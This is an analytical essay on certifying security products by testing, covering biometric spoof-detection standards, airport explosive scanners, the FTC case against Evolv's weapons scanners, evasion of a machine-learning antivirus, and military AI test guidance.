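APCER = attacks of one type that the spoof detector takes for real people ÷ all attacks of that type

BPCER = real people whom the spoof detector takes for attacks ÷ all attempts by real people

IAPAR = attacks of one type that the whole system accepts ÷ all attacks of that type

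An attack counts towards IAPAR only if it gets past the spoof detector and matches the victim, so IAPAR can be much lower than APCER for the same product.

ISO/IEC requires testers to rate each type of attack separately. It explains why with an example in which two systems each face ten types of fake, 100 times each. The first detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90 per cent overall. The second detects 85 per cent of every type. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time.

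The standard acknowledges that error rates for one set of fake fingerprints may not apply to another, and that a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. Forgers can vary the material, thickness, moisture and age of a fake, which makes tens of thousands of types possible. The standard lets its users set the pass marks.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logins without passwords, sets requirements for testing biometric systems. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an accredited laboratory enrols 15 volunteers and chooses 14 types of attack. It makes one fake of each type for each volunteer, 210 in all, and tries each fake ten times, so each type of attack gets 150 tries. The laboratory also compares volunteers with one another to measure accidental matches.

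| Certificate | Volunteers for matching | Accidental matches allowed | Successful attacks allowed per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device login, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 15% (22 of 150) |
| Device login, level 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 15% (22 of 150) |
| Device login, level 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% (10 of 150) |
| Device login, level 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 7% (10 of 150) |
| Remote face check, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7%, and 4% over all types |
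| Remote face check, level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, and 4% over all types |

For device logins, the text and table in FIDO's document disagree about which limit on accidental matches applies at each level. The table is probably right, since 25 volunteers form only 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 pairs, far too few to support a rate of one in 10,000. FIDO asks for 80 per cent confidence, so the 3 in the rule of three becomes 1.61. If none of the 300 pairs matches, the rate is at most 1.61 ÷ 300, or about 0.54 per cent. The maker must supply its own data to support a stricter claim.

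A product has to meet the limits on attacks for all 14 types, which makes them harder to meet than they look. If it accepts 4 per cent of attacks of every type and the tries are independent, it has about a 57 per cent chance of passing at the 7 per cent limit. If it accepts 3 per cent, the chance rises to 92 per cent. The FIDO Alliance therefore expects makers to aim well below the limit.

The tries are unlikely to be independent, though, because each fake is used for ten of them. A product could accept one volunteer's gelatine finger all ten times, reject everyone else's, and still pass the test. An attacker also needs only one success. A remote face check must stop a user after five tries, but if a fake works 7 per cent of the time, five independent tries give an attacker about a 30 per cent chance of getting in.

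### How the spoof tests changed

FIDO's working groups, whose members include companies that sell these products, set the threat model. The groups sort attacks by the time, skill and equipment required. Level A covers what a beginner can do in a day, such as printing a photograph from social media. Level B allows up to a week and some skill, for example to make a paper mask or a gelatine finger. Level C includes silicone masks and more sophisticated deepfakes, and FIDO does not require testing at this level. A certificate is therefore little evidence that a product would stop a well-funded criminal.

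The test has become harder over time. Under a draft from January 2018, most types of attack could succeed up to 20 per cent of the time, and no type more than 50 per cent. FIDO lowered the limit to 7 per cent in 2020, then added an easier grade with a 15 per cent limit in 2021. In August 2023 it added deepfake videos shown to the camera on a screen. Laboratories must also tailor four of the eight Level B attacks to the product's technology, a modest form of adaptive attack. Unlike a real attacker, the laboratory gives the maker the attack recipes well in advance.

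Other testers use different limits. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, by the test laboratory iBeta (2022), describes the laboratory's second-level test, which covers only the spoof detector. The test used 10 volunteers, five types of attack and 750 tries, and allowed 1 per cent of tries to succeed. Materials for each type of attack cost up to $300. A buyer who reads only that a product "conforms to ISO 30107-3" cannot tell which limit it met.

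A US government test suggests that the spoof detectors on sale vary widely in performance. Companies submitted 18 products to the Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems, which require nothing special of the user, met the minimum for detecting attacks. It missed 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of real users. Three of the six active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, met or exceeded the minimum. One of these stopped every attack but rejected about 6 per cent of real users, more than the 5 per cent allowed. The organisers did not name the products, so outsiders cannot check how many of the weaker ones held certificates.

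Biometrics is the strongest case for certification by testing, though only for a stated list of attacks. Independent laboratories share definitions and publish their methods, and FIDO has revised its pass marks as evidence came in. The sceptic's first premise, that shared tools and thresholds are missing, is largely false for biometrics. The fourth premise, that attackers look for what the tests missed, is better supported.

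### Deepfakes that bypass the camera

Someone who opens a bank account on a phone sends the bank a video of their face. A criminal can tamper with the phone's software so that a deepfake replaces the camera's video before the recognition system analyses it. No fake object appears in front of the lens, so a good result in a test with masks and screens does not show that a product can resist this attack.

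ISO had included this route in a diagram of nine points where a biometric system can be attacked. But CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) explains that the ISO/IEC 30107 tests cover only the first point, the sensor. At the second, an attacker replaces the data behind the sensor, which CEN calls an injection attack. CEN wrote the document to try to fill this gap, because no national or international standard existed for such attacks.

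Germany's cybersecurity agency and the European Association for Biometrics were already examining injection attacks in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. CEN published its specification in November 2024. FIDO's January 2025 rules still require only that the maker describe its protections and that the laboratory check the description, although FIDO says later versions may include attempts to break in.

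The new test also works differently. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) quotes an expert who contrasts the statistics of biometric testing with the question security testers ask, "did I get in or not?" A success rate over 150 tries is of little use when a criminal who finds a way to replace the video once can have a program repeat it thousands of times.

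CEN's specification instead rates how difficult each attack is. Testers assign points for the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attack requires, and for how hard it is to obtain a likeness of the victim's face. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post that iBeta sponsored, an iBeta specialist recalls that level 2 covers attacks scoring up to 39 points and level 3 those scoring up to 49. When a new tool makes an attack easier, the attack's score falls and it may move to a lower level. The committee therefore doesn't have to rewrite the standard for each new tool, but someone still has to notice the tool and rescore the attack.

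This is close to a rating of how much effort an attack takes, like the one for safes, and it goes out of date in the same way. iBeta began offering the test in June 2026 and expects the international version, ISO/IEC 25456, in 2027. Another ISO/IEC project, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is meant to make tests of deepfake detectors comparable. The test changed in response to new attacks, but years later, and in the meantime a product could pass every recognised test and remain open to a known attack.

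### Airport scanners and secret tests

A US law passed in 1990, after the Lockerbie bombing, requires certification of baggage scanners that detect explosives. A scanner must detect, under realistic conditions, the kinds and amounts of explosive that could bring down an airliner. The first scanner was certified in 1994. Today the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets the requirements, and a government laboratory near Atlantic City tests scanners on bags with and without real explosives.

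The European Civil Aviation Conference, an association of 44 states, coordinates tests at several national laboratories. Each country originally decided for itself what to do with the results. Under rules from 2020, the European Commission can give equipment an "EU Stamp", which is valid throughout the Union.

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic keep the required detection rates and the exact test contents secret. They base the threat model on intelligence about what terrorists might use, and can change it without telling the public. Secrecy also makes it harder for makers to train their scanners to the test. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets because knowledge of them can influence training. A maker that learns only whether its scanner passed gains at most one bit of information per attempt, which is almost useless for training. But makers need to know what their scanners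 missed to improve them, and this feedback reveals more of the test each time.

Conventional detection software follows rules that an assessor can inspect. A CT scanner measures the density of each object in a bag, and some scanners also estimate its average atomic number, which depends on the chemical elements in it. The software then applies a rule of this form:

alarm if density and atomic number fall within a listed range, and mass exceeds a limit

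If intelligence agencies learn of a new explosive, engineers can add a range for it. Some harmless foods may fall in that range, and the laboratory can measure how many extra false alarms this causes.

A learned detector has no such list of densities. To teach it about a new explosive, the maker has to retrain the model on scans of that explosive, which few companies may legally handle. Retraining could make the model worse at detecting older threats, so the laboratory has to repeat the whole test. A list of densities was never enough for guns and knives, which software recognises mainly by shape. The European conference has added a separate test category for software that finds such items automatically.

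Buying the algorithm and the scanner from different companies raises further problems. Traditionally, one firm made the scanner and its software, and one approval covered both. The TSA and several European airports want an open design in which any approved algorithm can read images from any scanner, using a common file format. This would let specialists compete, but a model trained on one scanner's images may do worse on another's. Six scanners and five algorithms make 30 combinations to test, and an update to any scanner or algorithm affects several of them. If a combination misses a bomb, the two suppliers may blame each other.

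Outside developers often lack the security clearance to see the requirements, so a research centre at Northeastern University in Boston has given them scans of harmless stand-ins for explosives, such as clay, rubber and salt water. Developers can use these scans to show that their software is promising, but only the secret test can show that it finds explosives.

A checkpoint can fail even when its machines have been approved. In 2015 the US press reported that undercover government testers had carried mock bombs or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The full results are classified, so the public cannot tell how far machines, staff or procedures were to blame. Such tests are still valuable because they measure the whole system against people trying to beat it. Many scanners also add pictures of fictitious threats to the images of real bags and record whether the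 operator notices, which solves part of the monitoring problem for security products.

Approvals can also turn out to be wrong. Some newer European scanners were approved to screen bottles larger than 100 millilitres inside hand luggage. In September 2024 the European Commission, which can restrict equipment already in use, withdrew that approval because of what it called a temporary technical issue, and passengers had to go back to small bottles. In 2025 it allowed larger containers again for one scanner model. The Commission did not say what the fault was, so outsiders cannot judge whether the scanners or the original tests were inadequate.

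Airport screening suggests that certification can work when a government sets the requirements, controls the test and keeps checking afterwards. But the pass mark is secret, so anyone without a clearance, whether an airport or a passenger, has to trust that it is high enough.

### Weapons scanners without a common test

Schools, stadiums and hospitals also buy scanners, but no government has to approve those scanners first. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sold them a walk-through scanner that it promoted as an intelligent alternative to the metal detector. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, more than 800 schools in 40 states were using it by 2024.

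In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of deceiving its customers. The agency said Evolv had claimed that its scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70 per cent. The FTC alleged that the scanner had missed weapons in several schools while raising alarms at laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 it reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. After the school made the scanner more sensitive, it had what the agency called "a 50% false alarm rate". This could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of all scans produced false alarms.

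The settlement order bans Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, testing or its use of AI. It also required the company to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The BBC, whose investigations had challenged Evolv's claims, reported that the company did not admit wrongdoing.

In 2022 the BBC reported that Evolv's scanner had missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs during a private assessment. The public version left out this figure. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 60 per cent. In early 2024 the BBC reported that Evolv had wrongly claimed that a British government agency had tested its scanner. Schools had no recognised certificate to ask for, so they could not easily tell a thorough test from a favourable summary.

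New York City tried the scanners in 20 subway stations in 2024. The digital-rights group EFF reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. About 4 per cent of scans led to a false alarm, and about one alarm in eleven was for a knife. This trial did not establish how many weapons the scanners miss either, because nobody searched the passengers who set off no alarm. The city could have measured this by sending testers through with known weapons.

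Demand for such products has survived, and Evolv's revenue grew in 2025. In January 2025, a camera system from another company, Omnilert, failed to detect the gun of a student who killed a classmate at a Nashville school, apparently because no camera had a clear enough view. The school district then began a trial of Evolv scanners there. In October, Omnilert's software at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed the teenager who was holding it.

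This case supports the sceptics most directly. The seller effectively set the threat model, no independent body updated the test, and buyers relied on marketing. But it does not show that certification is impossible. A tester can carry a gun or knife through a scanner, and walk-through metal detectors have had a published US standard for decades. Nobody had made a comparable test compulsory for the new scanners. The FTC acted only after thousands of sites had bought them, and it examined whether the claims had support, a much narrower question than whether the product was good enough.

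### An antivirus program that did well in tests

Older antivirus programs compare files with a list of known malicious ones. The American company Cylance instead sold a program that used a learned model to estimate from a file's features whether it was malicious. In 2018 SE Labs, a British test laboratory, published a study that Cylance had commissioned. The laboratory tested a May 2015 version of the model on attacks that appeared later. The model could recognise threats that appeared, on average, about two years after that version.

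That was an impressive result and a fair test of distribution shift, since malicious software had changed a great deal and the frozen model still recognised it. But the people who wrote those later programs had generally not designed them to defeat this model.

In 2019 two Australian researchers found a way to fool a machine-learning product that detects malicious files. Its model gave unusual weight to signs that a file belonged to one popular, harmless program, a preference the company had apparently introduced to prevent false alarms. The researchers added harmless material from that program to 384 malicious files, which still worked as before. They reported that the model then classified close to 90 per cent of them as safe.

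The same addition worked on most of the files, so no one had to find a new weakness for each. A measure that reduced accidental errors had also made it easier to cause errors deliberately, but it would have looked like an improvement in a test on ordinary files.

Cylance replied that this was not a universal bypass, because it affected only one of the product's protective components. That reply is partly persuasive, since the researchers had mainly tested how the model classified files, and another layer might have stopped some of the programs once they ran. Cylance also released a fix within days, which supports the case for relying on monitoring and updates. However, the researchers had published their finding, which a criminal would have kept secret.

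A contest later that year gave similar results on other models. Participants had to alter 50 malicious files so that they evaded three freely available learned detectors and still did the same harm. The best participant succeeded with all 50 files against all three. Participants could study the detectors in more detail than most criminals could study a commercial product.

Test laboratories chose the attacks used for the original scores, mostly by collecting ones already in circulation. Some have since added tests that imitate a targeted intrusion, including one by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives that uses 15 attack scenarios. This is an improvement, but a product that stops all 15 could still miss up to 18 per cent of similar attacks, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and that figure does not cover an attacker who has studied the product. On attacks, the case favours the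 sceptics, because the high scores were accurate but did not measure what a buyer worried about determined attackers needed to know.

### Military systems

An army can expect its enemies to study captured equipment and invest heavily in defeating it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) tells test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in input can alter a model's output, and its behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data. Developers also change their systems so often that test results soon go out of date. These problems make it hard to generalise from particular tests, which is much of what sceptics argue.

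The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, while developers are still collecting data and training models. Testers should help write requirements that a practical test programme can check, and use mathematical proof to supplement physical trials. Commanders should consider test results when planning how to use the system, for instance results that show where operators trust it too much. The guidebook also covers runtime assurance. It leaves problems specific to generative AI for later editions, although armed forces are already using such models.

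In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues describe how a test team might handle deliberate attacks. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons technology for the US government. The team first agrees on the threat model with the system's owners, then looks for every point at which an attacker could influence the machine-learning model. It attacks both the model and the equipment around it, since replacing a stored model file or changing an alarm threshold may be easier than crafting a deceptive picture. The team then works out how each successful attack would affect the mission.

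The approach used by Smith and colleagues produces a list of risks and possible repairs rather than a pass or fail result. They also stress that a team with access only to the finished system will struggle to reconstruct the decisions behind it. Their approach suits the military, because a drone that counts lorries and a missile-warning system face different enemies. But if each project team chooses its own threat model, a commander cannot easily compare two systems, and a team under time pressure may assume a weak attacker.

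DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to improve the defences through its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which ran from about 2020 to 2024. When DARPA announced the programme, it noted growing pessimism among researchers, who suspected that defences were much harder to build than attacks.

In one of the programme's studies, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, printed patterns designed to make object detectors report objects that were not there. They took more than 1,000 photographs of the patterns in public places, from different distances and angles and in different light. The patterns often failed under these conditions, so the success of attacks on digital images may overstate the danger outdoors. But some still worked, occasionally even on models whose weights the researchers had not used to design them. Other software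 could often flag the patterns as suspicious. However, the researchers had not designed most of the patterns to evade such software, so this is weaker evidence of how well it would work against an enemy who knows it is there.

GARD's most lasting products seem to be tools for testing. They include Armory, a platform for comparing defences against attacks under the same conditions, and additions to the toolbox that HEART later adapted for the Pentagon. Google contributed a set of defences already known to be broken, so that developers could practise finding the faults. This focus on testing was sensible given how many defences had failed, but it also suggests that GARD did more to reveal weak defences than to produce a general one.

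There is little public evidence of how military projects have applied the six years of research and the detailed guidebook. In 2025, DARPA began a successor programme, SABER, to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions. It argued that the Defense Department had no established way to do this for systems already in the field. The earlier work had therefore not yet produced a routine test against a capable enemy.

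The Pentagon has also reduced one of its independent checks. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees the final, operational tests of major weapons to shrink from 94 people to about 45, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save money. The guidebook's recommendations still stand because they came from a different office, which advises on testing during development. But they depend on skilled people joining projects early and staying with them, and the operational test office now has fewer people to check the results.
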